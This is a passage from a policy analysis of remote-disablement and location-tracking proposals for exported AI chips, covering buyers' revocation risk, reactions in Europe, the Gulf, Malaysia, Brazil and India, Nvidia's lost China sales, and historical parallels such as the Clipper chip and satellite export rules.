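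Stockpiling makes most sense before operating licences are introduced. A buyer could order chips that lack the licence check earlier than planned and use them immediately. Storing chips unused is expensive. If value falls 30 percent a year, a chip that sits idle for its first year loses 41 percent of its value if the owner still retires it on the same date. Even with flat rents, it loses 24 percent.

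Some buyers would refuse the chips altogether. An air-defence command or the operator of a national payments system has to plan for the worst case, and a 2.3 percent discount would not make a sudden shutdown tolerable.

### Assurances a buyer could enforce

A government that wanted to keep these customers could promise to limit its use of revocation. The table shows how much each promise would reduce the price cut for a buyer who fully believed it, starting from the cuts of 2.3 and 10.7 percent in the original example.

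| Assurance | Assumed effect | Cut at 2% yearly risk | Cut at 10% yearly risk | Could the buyer enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | Halve the yearly risk | 1.1% | 5.5% | Hardly |
| 90 days' notice | Chips run 90 days longer | 2.0% | 9.4% | Yes, through long licences |
| One year's notice | Chips run a year longer | 1.1% | 5.3% | Yes, through long licences |
| Compensation | Repays 80% of the lost value | 0.5% | 2.1% | Only if the money is out of the government's reach |
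| Exemption for allies | Removes nine-tenths of the risk | 0.2% | 1.1% | Hardly |
| Shared signing keys | Remove three-quarters of the risk | 0.6% | 2.8% | Partly, through the chip |

The government could publish a list of triggers, the events that would permit revocation. If half of a buyer's risk came from trade disputes and realignment, a list that excluded both would halve that risk. But the government would decide whether a trigger had occurred, and it could rewrite the list. A foreign buyer could sue in a US court, but the court would probably defer to the president on national security. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licensing authorities should be able to prove which licences they have or have not issued. Such proof could show that the government had broken a promise, but it would not restart the chips.

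Advance notice of a shutdown is easier to guarantee because the chip itself can enforce it. If every chip always had at least a year left on its licence and accepted no stop commands, officials could not shut one down with less than a year's notice. However, a year's delay would remove most of a shutdown's effect on a country's share of world computing power. The government might agree to 90 days far more readily, but that would shrink buyers' discount for revocation risk by only about an eighth.

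A sanctioned company would struggle to collect compensation, because American banks would have to freeze the payment. A trustee in a neutral country could hold the money, but would have to withstand US pressure. Paying for the chips in instalments would work better, because the buyer could stop paying if the chips were disabled. The chipmaker or a leasing company would then bear the loss, so it would charge more.

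An exemption for allies would remove most of the risk while the alliance lasted. It would not protect a buyer if the alliance broke down, because the exporting government would withdraw the exemption for the same reason it wanted to revoke the chips. Even if a treaty guaranteed the exemption, normally only the buyer's government could bring a complaint, not the buyer. Allies can also lose favoured status while remaining allies, as the 18 partners in the AI Diffusion Rule's top tier did within four months.

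When governments share control of the signing keys, the buyer's risk depends heavily on how many of them must sign a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that accept a licence from any one of several governments, and chips that need signatures from a majority or from all of them. Suppose the US government shares control with two others, and any one of the three can renew the licence. If each of the others would join a US refusal half the time, independently, a 2 percent yearly risk of revocation falls to 0.5 percent. If each would join 80 percent of the time, it falls only to 1.3 percent. Requiring all three signatures would increase the buyer's risk, because any one government could then stop the chips.

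The any-one rule would not need a court, because a chip would run with a foreign government's signature even if the US government objected. The rule could still fail if the US government controlled the firmware or threatened the other signers with sanctions. The US government would have a strong reason to reject the rule, because either of the other governments could license a smuggled chip.

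## Allied and non-aligned markets

A company can treat the risk of revocation as a cost and ask for a discount, but a government also has to decide whether its hospitals, banks and army should run on hardware that another state could disable. Since 2025, governments outside China have complained about this dependence and announced large spending plans to reduce it. So far they have replaced American software far more often than American AI chips.

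### Two predictions about sales

Supporters of chip verification argue that it would let Washington approve sales it would otherwise refuse. Critics reply that any remote control pushes partners towards other suppliers. Both can be right, because a sale needs a US government that allows it and a buyer that accepts the terms. The number of chips sold is

Q = min(A, W)

where A is the number the US government would approve and W is the number buyers want on the terms offered.

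The table uses invented figures for two countries. Buyers in each country want 100,000 chips. US officials approve only some orders from the first country because they fear diversion, but approve all orders from the second.

| Terms of sale | Approved in the first country (A) | Wanted (W) | Sold in the first country | Sold in the second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
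| Location checks | 70,000 | 98,000 | 70,000 | 98,000 |
| Location checks and remote disablement | 85,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |

In the first country, location checks raise sales because the need for US approval had been limiting them. Adding remote disablement wins more approvals but drives away more buyers than those approvals add. In the second country, both features can only reduce sales. Most of Europe resembles the second country because its ordinary buyers need no US licence. The Gulf states and Southeast Asia are closer to the first.

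The critics' argument depends on how far W would fall. A commercial buyer that expects a 2 percent chance of revocation each year wants only a few percent off the price, so if W fell by a third, most of the drop would have to come from governments forbidding or discouraging the purchase.

### Europe

#### The "kill switch" debate

European worries about a US "kill switch" began with cloud services. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and in May reporters found that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. A single disputed incident led the court to switch, though it was also under direct threat of sanctions and had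 a usable alternative.

The debate intensified sharply on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time Washington had effectively used the off switch Europeans feared. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The German broadcaster DW reports that the British government asked for an exemption and did not get one.

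Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials apparently wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, including Americans, and were not targeting Europe. They had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American product at home. Export controls were the strongest tool available, and they apply to foreigners. This is the more convincing reading of the public evidence. Anthropic has since released a newer version, Fable 5.2, for general use.

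That explanation should only partly reassure a chip buyer. If US officials discovered something dangerous about a type of chip or the work people did on it, the law would again give them more power over foreign users than over American ones, so a foreign buyer could lose its computing even if no one was targeting it. Allied status gave little protection in June. According to Christakis, the US government consulted no allies and set a deadline of about ninety minutes. An exemption for allies would remove most of a buyer's risk only if officials applied it under similar pressure.

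The comparison with chips is limited because Anthropic controlled the servers its models ran on. Chips in a French data centre would have kept working through the June order unless they needed renewals from the United States.

#### Laws and money

The European Commission had proposed a response nine days before the order. Its European Technological Sovereignty Package covers chips, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years. The Commission has not decided where the money will come from, according to Nolan.

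One of the package's two main laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or by 17 to 25 percent a year. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, so the EU's share would probably fall even if the plan succeeded and European operators kept installing better chips.

The same law would sort cloud services into four tiers of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American companies could not meet the standards for sensitive government work, because the US CLOUD Act can require them to hand over customers' data. But only around 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest. The law is still a proposal. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI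 infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were arguing in November that it should give Europe more control over essential technologies.

Sovereignty tiers of this kind address who runs the cloud and whose courts can demand the data. A European operator with a data centre full of Nvidia chips could presumably reach a high tier. If those chips needed operating licences, the US government could still stop them despite the sovereignty certificate.

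The largest spending plan is for seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission invited companies to bid for them in July 2026. *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026) describes €10 billion of public funding meant to attract €20 billion from private investors, and reports that European leaders fear other states could "weaponise" Europe's dependence on foreign technology. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the money is committed and that the chips will be American.

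Seven sites would hold at least 700,000 chips. If each chip matched Nvidia's B200, that would be about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The project would therefore greatly increase the amount of computing in Europe that a US renewal system could cover, although politicians present it as a step towards independence.

The EU's financing of the sites also favours the leading supplier. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's call for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and puts the cost of each site at €4–5 billion or more. Private investors are paying two-thirds of that and will want chips that customers already know how to use, and most customers' software runs on CUDA.

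#### What Europeans have stopped buying

Most actual changes of supplier have been in office and internet software. Nolan reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved public-sector infrastructure off Microsoft, and that the European Parliament has replaced Google's search engine with one from the French company Qwant. The Parliament said it made the change because of the collection of personal data, so this is weak evidence of fear about a shutdown. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wired investigation that found dozens of European governments, companies and organisations leaving, or planning to leave, US technology firms because of the kill switch.

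Surveys show that European businesses are much more worried about a US technology shutdown than prepared for one. Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American email and storage, surveyed 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany. About three-quarters feared a shutdown, and 67.8 percent said they would move to a European provider if one happened, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*. Fewer than half had a tested and documented plan for keeping the business running. Proton benefits from such fears, and firms that say they would move after a shutdown have presumably not moved yet. Waiting would be riskier for chips than for email, because replacement chips could take months to arrive.

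European AI projects have mostly kept buying from Nvidia. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that opened in 2025 as Europe's fastest, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral, the French company that politicians most often name as Europe's answer to American AI, announced in June 2025 that it would build a computing service on 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Alice Recoque, a large supercomputer planned for France, will instead use processors from AMD, which is also American.

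Europe makes no substitute at this scale. The French company SiPearl designed the Rhea processor for European supercomputers, but it is a general-purpose chip and would replace few of the GPUs used for AI. German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has suggested pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Members could then share machines in an emergency, but if they had all bought American chips, a common embargo or a loss of renewals could affect much of the pool at once.

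Europe does have a means of retaliation. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A US government that switched off chips in Europe would have to consider the effect on its own supply. This raises the direct cost of revocation, C in the decision rule, far more than any protest from a country without such a company would.

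### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want more American chips than the US government has been willing to let them buy freely. Both have cheap energy, large state funds and close business ties with China. Since 2023 they have needed US licences for advanced chips. They are the best evidence that a buyer will accept strict conditions to get approval.

Before it received its American chips, G42, the UAE's main AI company, agreed under US pressure to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. G42, a wealthy customer, moved away from Chinese suppliers because American chips were worth more to it, whereas critics of remote control predict that American demands drive customers towards China.

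In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a plan for a giant data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The draft terms reportedly allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to bring its security rules closer to those of the US. The first direct approvals came six months later, in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

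Microsoft's experience also supports the argument for safeguards. In November 2025, the company said it had obtained US licences for chips equivalent to 81,900 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. It attributed the approvals to its work on the cybersecurity and national security conditions attached to the licences.

As far as is known, none of these approvals depended on chips that could be switched off. The US government relied on export licences, reports and American operators, who control the machines day to day while the host country supplies the land and power. If the UAE received 500,000 chips in a year under the draft terms, American companies would hold 400,000 of them, and a US sanctions order could make those companies close local customers' accounts within days. Only the 100,000 chips held by G42 would be beyond the reach of such an order, so post-sale revocation would mainly add control over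 that fifth of the total.

In 2025 the Gulf states had few alternatives to American chips. Huawei reportedly offered the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand of its older Ascend chips but had closed no sales by July. Humain has spread its orders among Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which protects it against one company's delays or prices but still leaves it subject to the US government.

Supporters can therefore cite the Gulf as a success for conditional access. The Gulf case is weaker evidence for location checks in particular, because officials accepted several safeguards together and nobody can tell which of them led to the approvals. It is no evidence that buyers would accept remote disablement.

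### Southeast Asia and Brazil

The licence requirement of November 2026 applied to five countries that had been able to buy most chips without US approval. Their governments reacted cautiously. Malaysia's reaction was the most revealing because the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

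#### Malaysia

Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to data-centre construction, fell by as much as 19.35 percent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani still told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes a call for guidance and support to help local companies through licensing.

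On 1 December, the Malaysian minister Johari told parliament that the country could not stop illegal re-exports without knowing who was importing the chips, and asked the US government for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia has required its own permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, so it already had a law but lacked the records to enforce it. A shared location register would provide some of those records.

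Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia could accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. But Malaysia would not, he said, stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets.

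Anwar was discussing chip production and did not directly address switching off data centres, but his statement suggests how Malaysia might treat the two powers differently. The government seems willing to let Washington set terms for American companies' property and to help trace smuggled goods. It would probably object much more to a power over every owner in the country, which a shutdown in response to realignment would require.

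#### Vetted customers

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells the chips, told Martin that honest Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but supported them if they helped chips reach the right people.

That complaint points to a weakness in the supporters' argument. If verification is meant to widen access, buyers that agree to it should get something in return. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that can prove where all its chips are still needs a licence, while an American competitor nearby is exempt. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has promised faster approvals to customers who adopt Nvidia's location tool. Approval times over the next year will show whether the tool helps buyers.

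The exemption also changes the alternatives. The quickest way for a Malaysian firm to get more computing may be to rent it from an American cloud company such as Google, which has a $15 billion project in the country. Renting would avoid the wait for a licence, but the US could order the firm's account closed.

Malaysia has also shown how hard it is to turn openly to China for AI chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the statement within about a day, after a White House adviser drew attention to it. The order would have been tiny compared with the country's Nvidia imports, but it still caused a diplomatic problem.

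#### Brazil

Brazil's inclusion surprised many people in the country. BIS never explained why it had grouped Brazil with four Asian data-centre hubs, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The article gives a project at the port of Pecém as the most likely reason. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to this project, a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Souza thinks the rule targets the computing that Brazil hopes to sell to foreign customers.

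Stan notes that the rule exempts recommendation systems used by social media companies and online shops. This exemption could cover much of what ByteDance's TikTok does, but it would not cover training a large language model on the same chips.

The rule could also affect buyers with no Chinese connection. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that it could affect the purchase of a supercomputer by Brazil's federal government and the private data centres that the country supports through its Redata scheme. Queiroz stresses that the rule is a licence requirement, not an embargo, but the US government will decide each case by its own security criteria.

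Brazil's supercomputer will be a useful test of the critics' prediction of lost sales, because a state buyer can put political independence above cost and a scientific machine needs less of the commercial software written for CUDA. If Brazil chose a Chinese system after the US refused a licence or took a long time to decide, a US supplier would lose a sale as the critics predict, but because of licensing rather than any remote feature.

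### India

India has responded to the same dependence by moving closer to the United States. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. After the Anthropic order in June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the G7 for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, DW reports.

By late 2025 the Indian government's IndiaAI programme had assembled more than 38,000 AI chips that researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices. The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, which are all under US jurisdiction. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would have its own GPU in three to five years. Until then, India's main protection is its value to Washington as a partner against China, which may make a shutdown less likely but no harder to carry out.

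### What else a buyer could get

Huawei is the most serious supplier outside US control. The table compares two of Nvidia's chips with two that Huawei announced for 2026, using the makers' own figures.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,980 | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 180 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (planned for early 2026) | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
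| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned for late 2026) | 1,000 | 144 | 4 |

By this measure, a buyer would need 45,000 of the new Huawei chips to match 10,000 B200s. It might need more in practice, since its engineers would have to adapt their programs and link more machines. The Huawei chips compare better at running finished models, where memory often limits speed. The 950DT has more memory than an H100 and reads it slightly faster.

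Supply is the larger obstacle. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its older Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At roughly 0.8 of an H100 each, they would provide 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what Broadcom shipped in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Supplying the EU's seven gigafactories would take more than three and a half years at that rate. Huawei's newer chips will add to the total, but Chinese technology companies are competing for them.

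In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. A Brazilian or Saudi company that bought them to escape US control could therefore face US penalties for using them, and might also lose access to Nvidia's chips.

These limits explain why so few buyers have switched, but they will not last. A buyer facing a 10 percent yearly risk of revocation has reason to leave Nvidia once Chinese chips cost less than 12 percent more for the same work, even if Washington does nothing new. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase US leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to depend less on American AI later. The absence of lost chip sales in 2026 is consistent with that warning, which concerns a later effect.

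### Location checks and remote shutdown

So far the evidence favours supporters on location checks, but the argument over disablement is largely untested. A Malaysian minister wants more information about who holds chips, a reseller would install Nvidia's tool to get orders approved, and Gulf companies have accepted reporting duties. Europeans have complained most strongly about losing a service overnight. No government outside China is known to have refused a chip because the chip could report its location.

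Partners could have good reasons to resist location checks. A record of every chip in a country would show a foreign government where that country does its most important computing, and an ally's defence ministry might refuse to provide it. This objection would be much weaker for a commercial cloud company, whose sites are often public. The checks would also be easier to accept if the host government received the same data, as Malaysia has requested.

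Location checks are harder to separate from remote disablement if buyers think the first will lead to the second. A European security agency can check the published code of Nvidia's monitoring agent, but it cannot inspect the chip's firmware as easily, and a later update could add a licence check. An allied government that wanted location checks without remote disablement could ask for the right to examine firmware updates before installing them and to keep using an approved version. If the US government agreed, it would lose little protection against smuggling, as long as the approved version could still prove the chip's identity and answer location checks.

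The case for disablement is stronger in theory in countries where US approval limits sales. A buyer that cannot get chips may prefer revocable ones to none, and Washington could offer them for orders it would otherwise refuse. But the Gulf states obtained tens of thousands of chips without such a feature, so they would now see a demand for it as a worse deal than the one they have. The offer would appeal most to buyers with a poor record or uncertain loyalties, who would know that they are also the most likely to have their chips switched off.

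## What suspicion of shutdown features does to chipmakers' sales

China is the only country whose officials are known to have discouraged purchases of an American AI chip on the grounds that it might contain tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that the chip, its H20, had such functions, but sales never recovered. Sales also suffered because the US government had just restricted the H20, the chip was much slower than those Nvidia sold elsewhere, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

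### The H20 security dispute

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company and told it to explain alleged security risks in the chip and hand over documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It treated a debate about future chips as evidence about the H20, although Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act and nothing in the bill applied to chips already sold.

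Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, demanded convincing proof. On 10 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Officials reportedly asked large technology companies why they needed the chip and urged them to avoid it, especially for government work. Later that month Nvidia reportedly told some suppliers to stop working on the H20.

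The regulator is not known to have published any evidence of a hidden function. Nvidia could not easily prove that none existed, because a buyer cannot inspect billions of transistors and all the firmware that controls them.

Chinese officials soon discouraged purchases of other Nvidia chips too. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another product that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. In November the government reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

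The H200 met similar resistance in 2026, although it is far more powerful than the H20. Under the US conditions described in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. The test is meant to confirm that the chips stay within the performance limits, but a suspicious regulator could see it as a chance to tamper with them.

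Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked the H200 in January 2026, before Beijing gave several large companies conditional approval to buy it. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of the chips have reached the mainland, which would come to roughly $1 billion in sales at $25,000 each.

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's figures show how quickly the business shrank. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is the year to January 2025.

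| Period | Sales in China |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong, about 13% of total revenue |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the US licence requirement; another $2.5 billion that Nvidia could not ship |
| Quarter to July 2025 | No H20 sales to customers in China; Nvidia had expected to lose about $8 billion |
| Quarter to October 2025 | About $50 million of H20 sales, against a possible $2–5 billion |
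| Quarter to January 2026 | No revenue yet from H200 sales to China |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | No data-centre computing revenue from China |

The forecast in the last row comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's latest filing.

The write-downs came before the security dispute. In April 2025 Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and AMD expected one of up to about $800 million for the MI308, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Nvidia's actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials.

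In May 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. By October, he put it at zero. He used both figures to argue against US export controls, so they are not neutral measurements. The zero figure evidently refers to new sales of advanced chips, since older Nvidia chips were still in use across China.

Nvidia as a whole has hardly suffered. It reported in November that revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell most of the chips that China does not buy to other customers. Losing China would cost it more in a slump, and secwatch.observer reports that its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Chinese chipmakers also gain experience, as well as customers that Nvidia may not be able to win back.

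### How much of the loss came from suspicion

Suspicion of a shutdown function cannot explain two of Nvidia's losses in China. If Huang's figures are right, the company had lost nearly half its Chinese market before the regulator said anything about the H20. The US licence requirement then cost it roughly $10.5 billion in H20 sales by July 2025, counting the $2.5 billion it could not ship and the $8 billion it expected to lose the next quarter.

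The effect of suspicion on sales should be easiest to see in the quarter from late July to October 2025, when the US government was again granting licences and Nvidia thought it might sell $2–5 billion of H20s. It sold about $50 million. The shortfall was 3–9 percent of the company's $57 billion revenue that quarter, which is the most that suspicion could have cost it. If suspicion accounted for a third of the shortfall, the cost would be 1–3 percent of revenue.

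The true share may be even lower. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China. Chinese officials were also reportedly offended when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips, so that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. The H20 was also easier to give up than a better chip. It performs training calculations at about 15 percent of an H100's speed, although its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models.

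China has restricted American chips on security grounds even when nobody had proposed a shutdown feature for them. In May 2023, after a security review, the same regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The US government had recently tightened its controls on China's chip industry.

Smuggling is further evidence that the fear was mainly among officials. Chinese buyers kept buying Nvidia's most advanced chips illegally throughout 2025, often at high prices and without a warranty. A company that seriously expected the US government to switch off its chips would be unlikely to pay extra for them. A ministry or an army might worry more, since it has more to lose and is a more likely target.

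Suspicion was probably a small cause of the lost sales and a convenient justification for a policy that Beijing had other reasons to adopt. The proposals in Congress still did Nvidia some harm, because they gave the regulator a complaint that Chinese companies could not safely dismiss in public. A real shutdown feature would do more harm, because the regulator would no longer need to rely on speculation, and a private buyer that had ignored the warnings about the H20 would have to take such warnings seriously.

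### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published its fullest reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August 2025, five days after the summons. It had to assure Beijing that its chips had no kill switch and also persuade Congress not to require one.

Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch would be a single point of failure. Engineers normally use several layers of security so that one flaw does not expose the whole system. A switch built into every chip would give an attacker a way around those layers, and a flaw in the hardware could be impossible to repair. Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain its GPUs. It adds that such switches would damage trust in American technology even if nobody misused them.

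The danger is greater for stop commands than for expiring licences, although the authority that issues renewals would also be a single point of failure. Nvidia's list of machines makes the proposals sound broader than they are, because the Chip Security Act covers data-centre chips, not the small processors inside scanners and cars.

#### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites as a historical example the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Every call carried a short block of data, which police with legal authority could combine with both halves of the key to decrypt the conversation.

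In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. There are only 65,536 such codes, so a user's computer could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not decrypt it. Few private customers bought telephones with the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

Nvidia says that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. But Blaze's best-known attack on Clipper let users evade government access and did not let strangers listen to their calls. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner bypassing the licence check, which would be a problem for the government but not for other buyers.

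The Clipper chip is better evidence for Nvidia's argument about trust. The government announced the chip openly and explained who would hold the keys, but customers still did not want it.

#### Why disclosure is only a partial answer

Supporters of operating licences can fairly reply that a licence need not be a backdoor. Nvidia's post describes kill switches as controls that could disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent", but a buyer of a licensed chip could read the terms before paying, see the expiry date on a dashboard and test what happens when the licence runs out. Nvidia accepts optional software that customers control, such as monitoring tools and remote wipe on phones.

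The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American lenders fit cars with devices that stop the engine from starting if the borrower misses payments. Borrowers with poor credit accept these devices because they might not get a loan otherwise, while those with good credit can usually borrow without them. Similarly, a country that Washington distrusts might accept revocable chips because it might not get any otherwise, but most buyers in Europe or Japan can already get chips without the feature.

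An owner who can see when a chip's licence will expire still cannot make the authority renew it. A hospital that rents computing from the owner may never have agreed to the licence terms. A buyer who can see one control cannot be sure that the firmware contains no others. Disclosure would have done little for Nvidia in the H20 dispute, because it would have given the Chinese regulator written confirmation of the feature that worried it.

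### American satellites after 1999

Critics of chip controls often compare them with the US export rules on commercial satellites, an example of how a broad control can hurt an industry when foreign customers can buy elsewhere. American satellite makers had been launching on Chinese rockets, and engineers from Loral and Hughes helped investigate launch failures in 1995 and 1996. Members of Congress concluded that this had helped China improve its missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, effective March 1999.

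The change affected sales to allies as well as to China. American companies needed permission to export small components and even to discuss technical details with foreign customers. Owners of foreign satellites containing controlled American parts also needed US approval to send them to another country for launch. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering satellites that had none of those parts and so could be launched on Chinese rockets.

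By one widely cited industry measure, American companies' share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from about 63 percent before the change to about 42 percent in the years after. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2007, companies blamed the rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. A law passed at the end of 2012 let the president relax the controls, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014.

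People disagree about how much of the decline the controls caused. Demand for communications satellites fell after the telecoms boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers had been catching up with government support. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change a country's share substantially. The survey relied on companies that wanted looser rules and had to guess which orders they would have won. Still, the controls probably caused at least some of the loss, because Thales would have had little reason to design satellites without American parts if the rules had not made those parts troublesome to use.

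The satellite rules were closer to today's export licences than to a shutdown power. They caused delays and required further permission when an owner wanted to move a satellite, but they did not let the US government turn one off in orbit. A shutdown power could therefore frighten buyers more than the satellite rules did. But satellite customers could turn to established European suppliers, while few buyers of AI chips can yet find enough capable chips outside US control. US satellite makers' market share fell over several years, so Nvidia's strong sales in 2026 do not show that chipmakers will avoid a similar decline.

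### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

As with satellites, a scandal about technology reaching China has pushed Congress towards stricter controls on chips, and it has also changed what Nvidia is willing to accept.

The scandal concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia has struggled to account for. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that US agencies noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Mollman reports that Huang later told senators that inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in some of the boxes. The US Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation into the company. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases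 since February 2025.

The matter became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, when Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, became public. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, though Singapore has stressed that its investigation of her does not concern espionage. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Kress was interim chief executive when Nvidia announced its results on 17 November, but Jensen Huang was back in the post by the end of the month.

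Parts of the industry had accepted tracking by then. In June 2026 a group of companies signed a letter supporting location tracking for chips, three months after the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible.

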